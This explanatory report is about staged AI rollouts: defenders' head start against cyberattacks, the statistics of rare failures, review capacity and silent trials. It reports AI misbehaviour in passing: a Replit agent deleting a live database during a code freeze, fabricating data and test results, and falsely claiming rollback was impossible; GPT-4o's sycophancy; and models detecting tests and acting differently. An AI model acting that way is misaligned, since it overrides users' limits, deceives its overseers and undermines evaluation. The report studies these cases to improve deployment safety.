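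### Four months or seven

A simple calculation shows how much the length of the head start matters. Suppose attackers gain the capability either four or seven months after defenders, the two ends of the institute's range. Finding the flaws takes defenders two months. After that, they repair half of the remaining systems every 30 days, which is an assumption and not a measured rate. The share of systems still exposed when attackers catch up is

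0.5^((A − F) / H),

where A is the attackers' delay, F the time defenders need to find the flaws, and H the time they take to repair half of what remains, all in months of 30 days. With a four-month delay, defenders have two months for repairs, so a half of a half, or 25 per cent, stays exposed. With seven months they have five, and about 3 per cent stays exposed. The three additional months reduce the exposure to an eighth.

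| Time to repair half of the remaining systems | Exposed if attackers need 4 months | Exposed if attackers need 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 25% | 3% |
| 60 days | 50% | 18% |
| 90 days | 63% | 31% |

Slow repairs can waste most of a long head start. Defenders who have seven months but take 90 days to halve the number of exposed systems end up more exposed than those who have four months and take 30 days. Slow discovery is just as harmful. If finding the flaws took four months and each halving took 30 days, defenders with a four-month head start would still have every system exposed when attackers arrived, and those with seven months would have 12.5 per cent exposed.

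The calculation understates the exposure from old equipment. Some machines never receive updates, because their maker has gone out of business or nobody remembers they exist. If these make up a tenth of all systems, exposure rises from 25 to about 33 per cent in the shorter case and from 3 to about 13 per cent in the longer one. More time hardly helps such systems beyond a certain point, so their owners have to replace them or disconnect them from the network.

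It also assumes that attackers learn nothing until they have the model, but they can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what a patch repairs. Anthropic keeps the details of unrepaired flaws secret and publishes only a cryptographic fingerprint of them, which lets it prove later that it knew about a flaw. But nobody can hide a public patch, so the head start for a particular flaw may end on the day its patch appears, when almost no users have installed it. Automatic updates help most because they shorten the time between release and installation.

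A 30-day halving time looks fast compared with the evidence from Glasswing, where software developers had released patches for perhaps 7 per cent of the flaws after several months, and users still had to install them. Repair times also vary widely. A patch for a browser with automatic updates may reach most users within weeks, while an operator of power stations may wait for the next scheduled shutdown. An AI developer choosing early users would gain more from organisations that can repair quickly than from those that only own a lot of code. In a survey of US security leaders, cited by Help Net Security and run by a company that sells secure software, 37 per cent named finding more flaws than they can repair as the biggest barrier to safer software supplies. Only 11 per cent planned to put their next spending into more detection.

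### Large firms and allied states

Vetting favours organisations that already have resources and connections. All of Glasswing's named launch partners are based in the United States, and most are among the world's largest technology companies. Anthropic's Red Team tier requires a verified business, strict login controls and a business subscription. A large bank already meets these requirements, but a two-person security firm may not. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access. A water company in a country outside NATO and the EU has no comparable route to access.

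It makes sense to give the first places to organisations whose repairs reach the most people, such as the makers of widely used software. When Linux maintainers repair a flaw, a clinic in Bolivia can install the same patch as JPMorganChase. A large software maker can protect more clinics this way than the clinics could protect by scanning their own computers.

That reply covers shared software but not the clinic's own booking system, which no large firm will ever scan. It also holds only if the clinic has someone to install the patch. If nobody does, publishing the patch leaves the clinic worse off, because attackers now know where to look.

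Both companies have tried to help smaller defenders. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups in April and set up a $35 million fund in August, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Anthropic's Defense tier accepts small security firms and individual researchers, and OpenAI also approves individuals. But the $35 million fund consists of credits for using Claude. Maintainers can use the credits to have Claude write patches, but the credits don't pay anyone to check the patches, and checking is where the open-source work has slowed down.

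The objection that early access excludes other countries is harder to answer, because the exclusion may be partly intentional. Anthropic sees these cyber capabilities as another reason for the United States and its allies to keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Supporters could argue that some governments would use early access to attack others, and that a developer has little power over a foreign intelligence agency once the agency has the results. This is a good reason to refuse any intelligence agency, even an allied one, but a weaker reason to refuse a hospital or a water company. If a developer can't vet such an organisation, it could scan the organisation's software on request, without giving it an account, and send back only the flaws and proposed repairs. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large security projects of this kind. That body could also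 publish how many applicants it accepts, broken down by country and size of organisation, so that outsiders could see whom the vetting excludes.

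## What a limited rollout can and cannot reveal

A small first group of users is more likely to reveal a fault in a model when the fault is common, the group runs many tasks, and those tasks resemble later ones. A short formula can combine the first two factors. If the early tasks differ from later ones, more data of the same kind helps little.

### The chance of seeing a rare failure

Suppose Heron makes a certain dangerous error with probability p on each task. It completes one task without the error with probability 1 − p, and n independent tasks with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one error is therefore

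1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an error occurs on average once in 100,000 tasks, the expected number of errors in a trial of 100,000 tasks is one, but the chance of seeing at least one is only about 63 per cent. These two figures are easy to confuse. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, equate them in a footnote about a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. Such a model would produce one harmful output a day on average, but none on about 37 per cent of days.

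If each task independently has a probability p of error, the chance of seeing no errors in n tasks is (1 − p)^n. A trial has a 95 per cent chance of at least one error when this equals 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, n is about 3/p. For an error that occurs once in 100,000 tasks, the trial therefore needs about 300,000 tasks.

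By the rule of three, if a trial of n tasks produces no errors, the upper end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for the error rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, at least 95 per cent of trials of that size would produce at least one error. An error-free trial of 300,000 tasks is therefore good evidence that the rate is below about one in 100,000, but it can't show that the rate is zero.

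| Tasks in the trial | Chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 100,000 tasks | Upper bound on the error rate if none occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 2% | 0.15% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.003% |
| 300,000 | 95% | 0.001% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.0003% |

The table counts all errors, including those nobody notices. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly investigators looked for side effects before accepting a study's report that there were none. If Heron's monitors catch one error in five, the developer needs 1.5 million tasks for a 95 per cent chance of catching one. Those tasks would contain about 15 errors, of which the monitors would miss about 12.

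### A hundred similar users

The formula assumes that tasks are independent, but tasks from the same user resemble one another. An insurer that specialises in car claims may send Heron thousands of them without ever trying it on a claim for a flooded warehouse. Statisticians measure this resemblance with an intra-user correlation, ρ. It is 0 if Heron's failure on one of a user's tasks doesn't help predict how the user's other tasks turn out, and 1 if all of a user's tasks turn out the same way. When each user runs m tasks, the effective sample is the total number of tasks divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. This is the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative.

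Suppose 100 users run 3,000 tasks each and ρ is only 0.01. The divisor is 1 + 2,999 × 0.01, or about 31, so the 300,000 tasks provide about as much evidence as 9,700 independent ones. If none of them fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about one in 3,200 instead of one in 100,000. Survey statisticians devised this correction for averages, so it is only a rough guide for very rare failures, but even a slight resemblance between tasks from the same user weakens the evidence a great deal.

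More tasks from the same 100 users would barely help. However long the trial lasts, each user's tasks are equivalent to at most 1/ρ, or 100, independent tasks, so the whole group can provide at most 10,000. If 3,000 users ran 100 tasks each, the total would still be 300,000, but the effective sample would be about 151,000 and the bound on the failure rate would be 0.002 per cent. A developer that wants to learn about rare failures should therefore admit more and different users before it raises the limits for existing users.

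### Ten days or fourteen minutes

In a larger stage, failures appear sooner but do more damage before anyone can stop them. Suppose again that Heron fails once in 100,000 tasks and that the developer needs three days after the first failure to recognise the problem and stop use.

| | 10,000 tasks a day | 10 million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the first failure | 10 days | 14 minutes |
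| Time for a 95% chance of at least one failure | 30 days | 43 minutes |
| Expected further failures during the three-day delay | 0.3 | 300 |

At the smaller scale, there would probably be no further failure between the first one and the time use stopped. But if the developer opened access to everyone after a week, there would be an even chance that the failure had not yet appeared. In that case, the developer would discover it at 10 million tasks a day. A stage with 100,000 tasks a day is a reasonable compromise. The first failure would take a day on average to appear, and about three more would follow before use stopped.

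A faster response can replace some of this caution. If the developer cut the delay from three days to three hours, the large stage would produce about a dozen more failures instead of 300. Whether that is acceptable depends on what each failure does. It would matter little if the failures were badly worded letters, but deleting insurers' claims databases could put them out of business.

### What more trials of the same kind would miss

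All of these calculations assume that later tasks resemble the early ones. A million clean tasks from vetted firms are weak evidence about attackers, who search for the one wording that works. Angell and colleagues used a separate model to rephrase harmful questions, without adding any trick to defeat safeguards, and estimated how often each version would get a harmful answer. For one question to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, the worst of 25 rephrasings raised the probability from about one in 8 million to 28 per cent.

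Some models also behave differently when they suspect a test, so a release to real customers has an advantage over laboratory tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own work came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the records from conventional tests and about 5 per cent of those from ordinary use. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how people would grade or oversee it in 62 to 76 per cent of cases in alignment tests, but in only 0.12 per cent of cases in ordinary use.

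Good laboratory results are harder to interpret when a model can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra often recognised its tests. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were therefore not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more realistic check, a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Even if there had been no flags, 54,000 tasks could only have shown that the rate was below about one in 18,000. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

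Other harms appear only after long use or wide adoption. The insurer's handlers may gradually lose the ability to value damage themselves, which a four-week trial would not show. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview similarly missed faults that emerged in long working sessions. An error that is tolerable at one firm may become serious when every firm makes it. If Heron undervalues hail damage at one insurer, customers can switch to a competitor, but switching won't help if the competitors also use Heron.

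Some harms are so severe that a single case would be unacceptable. A developer can't rely on a trial to learn about these, because even the small stage in the example above produces an average of 1.3 failures before use stops.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A trial can go wrong even if it includes enough users, as OpenAI found with an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline tests had generally looked good. So had an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users.

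The warning came from expert testers, some of whom said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they were more worried about its tone and style and did not identify sycophancy. None of the tests in OpenAI's launch process measured sycophancy specifically. The company had to choose between its testers' impressions and its users' approval, and it launched the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched the results over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The faulty version was in wide use for about four days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's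 first statement on the problem.

A larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and the A/B test also used those ratings to judge the result, so a model that had learnt to win approval was likely to do well. Users may also enjoy a flattering answer at first but later regret acting on it. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

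OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also planned an "alpha" phase before some launches for users who want to give feedback. Their comments should be more detailed than a thumbs-up, but volunteers may be more enthusiastic than most users. Their feedback would be most useful alongside a specific test for sycophancy, which OpenAI also promised to add.

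### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

A developer can learn more from each task by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make use of the fact that a language model can answer the same prompt in different ways. A prompt that gets a harmless answer today might get a harmful one in 1 per cent of attempts, a figure they call its elicitation probability. If n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ each get one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

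1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

A thousand prompts at 0.1 per cent each give a 63 per cent chance, even though no single prompt reliably produces harm.

Wider use will probably include prompts with higher elicitation probabilities than any in the trial. To forecast these probabilities, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They find that among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the trial and extend it.

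Suppose the highest score rises by 0.5 with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. If the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 0.06 per cent and the worst of 1,000 has 1.1 per cent, extending the line gives about 6.6 per cent for the worst of 10,000 and 19 per cent for the worst of 100,000. The developer could therefore use a trial of 1,000 prompts to predict that wider use will include a prompt that fails about one time in five, before any user has typed it.

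When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86 per cent of cases. That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a forecast of 1 per cent could still mean a true risk of anything from 0.1 to 10 per cent. The researchers also assumed that later prompts come from the same source as those in the trial and that attackers do not adapt to the model.

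The forecasting method did worse in a later test on real prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured how likely a model was to begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompts was too low for all eleven models. One explanation is that a small sample can lack a whole kind of prompt. In another experiment in the paper, specially optimised attacks make up 0.32 per cent of the prompts, so a sample of 44 misses them about 87 per cent of the time. A line fitted to a sample without them describes only the milder prompts, and fitting it more carefully would not reveal the attacks.

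Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its rare failures follow the line more closely. In the experiment with optimised attacks, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But they trained only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and they warn that a model may learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

Measuring small elicitation probabilities also takes many attempts. When Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to Llama-3.1-8B, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of them in a single attempt, but to 74 per cent at least once in 10,000 attempts. To avoid so many attempts, they alter the model's internal activity so that it misbehaves more often, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer in 10 per cent of attempts, and the original is a thousand times less likely to give each of those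 answers. The estimate for the original is then 0.01 per cent. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer attempts, but it requires access to the weights, which outside auditors of a closed model usually lack.

OpenAI has tried to forecast more directly how a model will behave after release. Williams and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a newer model write another. They counted how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the new replies and compared the results with the rates in actual use after release. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Among kinds of disallowed content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the company's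 usual tests with difficult prompts.

The simulation was less useful for behaviours that changed little. For GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no better overall than assuming that no rate would change from the previous model. It also underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. It predicted 1.7 in every 100,000 cases, and the true figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated and real computing environments, which engineers can probably reduce.

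Rare behaviours are harder to measure. OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service with a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would still occur almost 5,000 times daily. Outsiders can run a less accurate version of the simulation with public conversations, such as those in the WildChat dataset. OpenAI found that 95 per cent of predictions from WildChat were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common fault from a very rare one, but not to tell whether a small improvement is real.

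### How drug trials differ

Drug companies have long tested new drugs in similar stages, typically on a few dozen people in phase 1, up to several hundred in phase 2 and up to several thousand in phase 3, and monitoring continues after approval. If nobody in groups of 30, 300 and 3,000 people has a certain reaction, the rule of three gives upper bounds on its frequency of 10, 1 and 0.1 per cent. A reaction that affects one patient in 50,000 will therefore most likely appear only after approval, just as a rare fault in Heron may appear only after public release.

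Studies of approved drugs also show the value of a comparison group. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients given a painkiller, enough to put the rate of liver problems below 2.4 per 1,000 if none occurred. But the researchers expected about 16 cases, so they included a control group of similar size to help show whether the painkiller was causing extra cases. A developer could create a comparison group by choosing at random which of 40 suitable firms get Heron first. If false claims then rose at all 40, Heron would be an unlikely cause.

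Complaints can alert a developer to a new kind of failure, but they are a poor substitute for this kind of study because they can't show how often the failure happens. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance advises drug companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from voluntary reports. Many patients never report a reaction, and many users of an AI model will not report a wrong answer or even recognise one.

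The comparison with drug trials fails when users try to cause harm, because patients do not search for ways to make a drug more dangerous. A jailbreak that one user discovers can work for thousands of people the same day, whereas one patient's liver reaction does not spread to others. A failure rate measured before the jailbreak was discovered may therefore be useless afterwards. Patients in a trial have also agreed to take the drug, but someone who receives a fraudulent letter written with Heron never agreed to take part and does not appear in any record of the trial.

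Developers keep changing a model's instructions, filters and weights, whereas a drug normally keeps the same active ingredient from trial to pharmacy. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this variation. A developer therefore can't assume that a rate measured in the first month of a rollout still holds in the sixth.

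AI developers have one advantage over drug companies: they can give an old and a new model exactly the same conversation and compare the replies, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. But OpenAI's simulation ends with the model's next reply. It doesn't show how people respond or how they change over weeks of conversation, so it could detect a flattering answer but not its effect on the person who receives it.

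## Matching the pace of rollout to the capacity to review

Even a well-designed trial reveals only the failures that somebody notices, and noticing them takes knowledge and time. An organisation can give a new tool to every employee in a day, but it can't train people to check the tool's output nearly as fast. Adoption may therefore create risk even if the tool makes no more errors than people did, because people catch fewer of the errors. Software companies provide good evidence that output can grow faster than the capacity to review it, but it is much less clear that this causes more harm.

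### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

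The company also had more active developers by then, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, which doubled the load on each reviewer.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without any comment | About 50% | About 50% |
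| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but on a smaller share of the total. Of every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, 39 had a human comment and 11 had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in the earlier period. Of those 310, about 65 had a human comment and 99 had no human review, nine times as many as before.

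He and colleagues nevertheless found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging a change labelled as AI-authored, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code base. The merge rate stayed roughly flat, although the share left unmerged rose from 9 to 15 per cent.

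These results count against the claim that lighter review lets more harm through. Perhaps much of the old review caught little, or the automated reviewers caught what people would have. But engineers revert a change only if somebody notices a fault and traces it to that change, and a security hole or badly organised code may take far longer than two weeks to cause trouble. Also, if the volume of changes triples while the share that is faulty stays the same, customers encounter three times as many faults.

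Other figures can support either side. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from the software company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests, took 91 per cent longer to review them and had 9 per cent more bugs. If these figures all cover the same work, bugs per merged pull request fell by about 45 per cent, even though the total rose.

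Thin review is also avoidable. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removes the gap, so a few prolific contributors probably account for most of it.

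### One reviewer and a growing queue

A simple model of a queue helps explain why a reviewer who copes easily with one workload can be overwhelmed by twice as much. Suppose changes arrive at random at an average rate of λ per hour, and one reviewer completes them at an average rate of μ per hour, with some reviews taking longer than others. If λ is smaller than μ, the average time a change spends waiting and under review is

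1/(μ − λ).

Suppose the average review takes an hour, so μ is 1. A reviewer who is busy 45 per cent of the time receives 0.45 changes an hour, and waiting and review together take an average of 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.8 hours, per change. With 2.09 times the work, the reviewer receives 0.94 changes an hour and the average rises to about 17 hours. The delay grows this much because random arrivals come in clusters, and a reviewer who is almost always busy has little spare time to clear them.

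| Growth in work | Reviewer busy | Average time per change, in review-lengths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 1.8 |
| 1.46-fold | 66% | 2.9 |
| 2-fold | 90% | 10 |
| 2.09-fold | 94% | 17 |
| 2.2-fold | 99% | 100 |

The delay depends heavily on how much spare time the reviewer had at the start, and the 45 per cent is only an assumption. A reviewer who was already busy half the time could not keep up with 2.09 times the work, and the queue would grow without limit. The size of the increase matters as much. He and colleagues mainly estimate that AI itself raised each developer's output by a factor of 1.46, which would be manageable in this example. They also regard their company as an unusually favourable case for AI, so many others will face a smaller increase.

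In the model, each review takes as long as before. At this company, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, which should make reviews longer, but reviewers can save time by reading less carefully. If the reviewer in the example spends half an hour on each change instead of an hour, a change takes an average of 0.94 hours to get through review, down from 1.8, even with 2.09 times as many changes. A manager who monitors only delays would conclude that review had improved.

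Something similar happened at the company, where the 90th-percentile time to finish a merged pull request rose to about 66 hours during 2025 and then fell. But for pull requests with a written human comment, it was still around 73 hours in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. The company had recovered its speed by sending fewer changes through careful human review.

Reviewers elsewhere report the same strain. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Since AI-assisted coding began, 56 per cent had found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22 per cent easier. About a third said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. Only 9 per cent of invited developers took part, and those who were struggling may have been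 more likely to respond.

### Ways to relieve the queue

In theory, adding reviewers works very well. In the example, having a second reviewer share the queue cuts the average time from 17 hours to 1.3. But a reviewer has to know the code well enough to see what a change might break, and people learn this partly by having colleagues review their own work. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62 per cent agreed that reviews now felt less like opportunities for mentoring. A company that neglects mentoring to get through its queue may have fewer qualified reviewers later.

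Automated reviewers can be added much faster than human ones, and they are improving. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes from public projects, each containing a bug that people had since confirmed. The best system named the bug in its top five comments in 71.9 per cent of cases, compared with 47.7 per cent for a model released five months earlier. Review capacity can therefore grow quickly, which weakens the claim that it must lag behind rollout.

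But the best AI reviewer missed more than a quarter of the bugs. AI reviewers' performance fell by up to 25.5 per cent on a large company's private code, where a reviewer more often needs to know the wider project. They also did worse on large changes, which AI coding tools tend to produce. The test covers only bugs that people eventually found, so it doesn't measure how many others both people and AI reviewers miss.

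*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues for relying on automated review anyway, because people who review AI-written code mostly approve it if it looks right and passes its tests, which takes time without providing real assurance. It proposes that an independent agent do the reviewing and that people step in only when the agent flags uncertainty or a change exceeds a set level of risk. The many approvals without comment at He and colleagues' company lend some support to the claim about reviewers, although a reviewer may also read a change carefully and have nothing to add. But an agent that overlooks a bug has no reason to flag uncertainty about it, so no person would check the change unless it exceeded the risk level.

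Automated review may not reduce reviewers' workload much while they still have to check its comments. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, even though 78 per cent thought it made their reviews better. This may be because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI. A more promising use is to have developers run the automated review on their own changes and fix what it finds before they ask a colleague to look. That works only if they understand those changes, and 49 per cent of respondents said developers were now more often unable to explain their own changes, while 26 per cent said less often.

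A company can also reserve human review for the riskiest changes. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) recommends that high-risk changes get independent tests, security checks, review by the people responsible for that code and a trial with a few users, and that low-risk changes get less. To bring the reviewer in the example back to 45 per cent, the company would have to exempt about 52 per cent of changes from human review, or more if the remaining ones take longer than average to review.

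Sorting changes by risk is difficult because somebody has to judge the risk before anyone has read the change closely. A developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues described an AI-written fix that solved the reported problem but introduced a fault into the way people normally view their mail. The team noticed the fault only after merging the fix. A company can test how well it sorts changes by having people review a random sample of those exempted from close review. If they check 300 and find no serious faults, the true rate of serious faults among exempt changes is probably below 1 per cent.

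Finally, the company can slow the rollout. If it admits new users only while reviewers are busy less than 80 per cent of the time, the reviewer in the example can handle 1.78 times the original work, with an average time of five hours. Slowing the rollout reduces output and delays learning. In a study by He and colleagues, a developer's output rose by only about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and most of the gain came with months of further use. The company in the study therefore had ten months' warning before output doubled. A slower rollout is worthwhile only if the company uses the time to train reviewers or improve its tests.

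### How a customer can stage its own use

An organisation that buys an AI service can prevent much of this trouble by limiting what the system may do until people can check its work. Each stage needs a test for entering it, a set of permissions, a record of what happens, and a way to return to an earlier stage. The table applies this to the insurer's use of Heron.

| Stage | Entry test | Permissions | Record | Way back |
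|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial beside existing work | Good estimates on last year's claims | Heron reads copies of new claims, and handlers don't see its estimates | Heron's estimate and the handler's decision on each claim | Switch Heron off; nobody depends on it |
| Advice only | Good estimates on new claims of every type, and enough handlers to check them | Heron shows an estimate but can't change the file | The handler's own estimate, Heron's advice and the final decision | Handlers return to working alone |
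| Action with approval | Handlers reject deliberately wrong estimates | Heron prepares payments, but only a handler can release them | Who approved each payment, how long they took and what they changed | Cancel unreleased payments and let handlers prepare new ones |
| Bounded independent action | Few errors in approved payments, and a successful rehearsal of stopping and restoring | Heron pays simple claims up to £500 each, within a daily total | A log Heron can't edit, plus full human checks of a random sample | Stop payments, restore the data and recover any money paid wrongly |

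Different uses can stay at different stages. The insurer might let Heron pay claims for cracked windscreens on its own while still limiting it to advice on house fires. Some uses may never justify independent action, because the saving is small or a wrong decision would be too hard to reverse.

### A silent trial in a children's hospital

Hospitals have used silent trials to test AI on current patients without affecting their care. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman et al., 2022) describes one at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. A reliable prediction could spare some infants painful tests and get others to surgery sooner.

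In the first test, on a random fifth of the original data, the model had an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients and hid its predictions from the clinicians. Its AUROC fell to 0.50. At the chosen threshold, the model classified every kidney as obstructed, including the 387 that were not.

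The researchers suspected that the patients had changed, because the new ones were younger and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adjusting for age and side barely helped. They then noticed that the original images were JPEGs, but many of the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the score to 0.85. After retraining on both sets of data, the model scored 0.91 in another silent trial.

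The random test could not have revealed the problem because it used the same kind of files as the training data. A clinician might have noticed that a model was flagging everything, but only after it had affected some patients' care. Even the improved model flagged about 46 per cent of the unobstructed kidneys, or roughly four false alarms for every obstructed kidney it found. An adopter needs to know the number of false alarms as well as the accuracy score, because someone must deal with each alarm.

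Duke University's health system therefore measures workload as well as accuracy. *Accelerating health system innovation* lists the number of alerts per shift and the time needed to evaluate each one among Duke's measures. The AI system also goes through a silent trial before clinicians rely on it. The insurer could do the same. If Heron flagged 120 claims a day and each took ten minutes to check, the work would take 20 hours a day. Three specialists working seven hours each would be busy 95 per cent of the time, which the queue example suggests is too much.

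A silent trial also allows tests on difficult cases before anyone could be hurt. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends checking for differences between groups of patients and trying images distorted by metal implants. But a silent trial hides the advice, so the insurer needs the advice-only stage to learn how people will respond to that advice.

### A database deleted during a freeze

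In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted his company's live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The deletion happened during a "code and action freeze", when nobody was supposed to change the live system. The incident illustrates the purpose of each part of a staged approach, though most details come from Lemkin's own posts.

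According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), Lemkin had imposed the freeze by telling the agent not to change any code without his approval. The agent could still run destructive commands on the live data. Ignoring the instruction would have done little damage if the agent had worked on a separate copy, or if the database had required a person to confirm each deletion.

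The record was unreliable too, because part of it came from the agent. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists reports that the agent produced fake data and fabricated test results. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not roll back the deletion, which delayed the recovery. The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that covered database changes, but Lemkin apparently didn't know he could use it. If he had practised restoring the database, he would not have had to ask the agent whether it was possible.

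Lemkin's good impression of the agent was also poor evidence that it was ready for live data. Tom's Hardware reports that he had complained about unauthorised changes and made-up data but still seemed positive at the end of the eighth day. He discovered the deletion the next day.

### Expertise and pressure

In older research, having technical specialists predicts adoption, and it probably also makes AI use safer. A database engineer, for example, would know how to separate test data from live data and restore a backup. But recognising wrong advice takes expertise in the task itself, and even experts have trouble with it.

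Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

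| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong. The figures don't transfer directly to practice, because the system was simulated and made many errors. A real system might give wrong advice less often, but users might then be less alert to it.

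*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research showing that junior trainees and non-specialists agreed with wrong AI advice more often, and that people deferred to a system more as its output became harder to check. Explanations of the AI's decisions did not reliably help and sometimes increased trust in wrong ones. The insurer would therefore do better to have handlers write down their own estimate before they see Heron's, at least for a sample of claims. It could also insert a few wrong estimates to measure how many handlers catch. Both measures take time, so the insurer has to include that time in the reviewers' workload.

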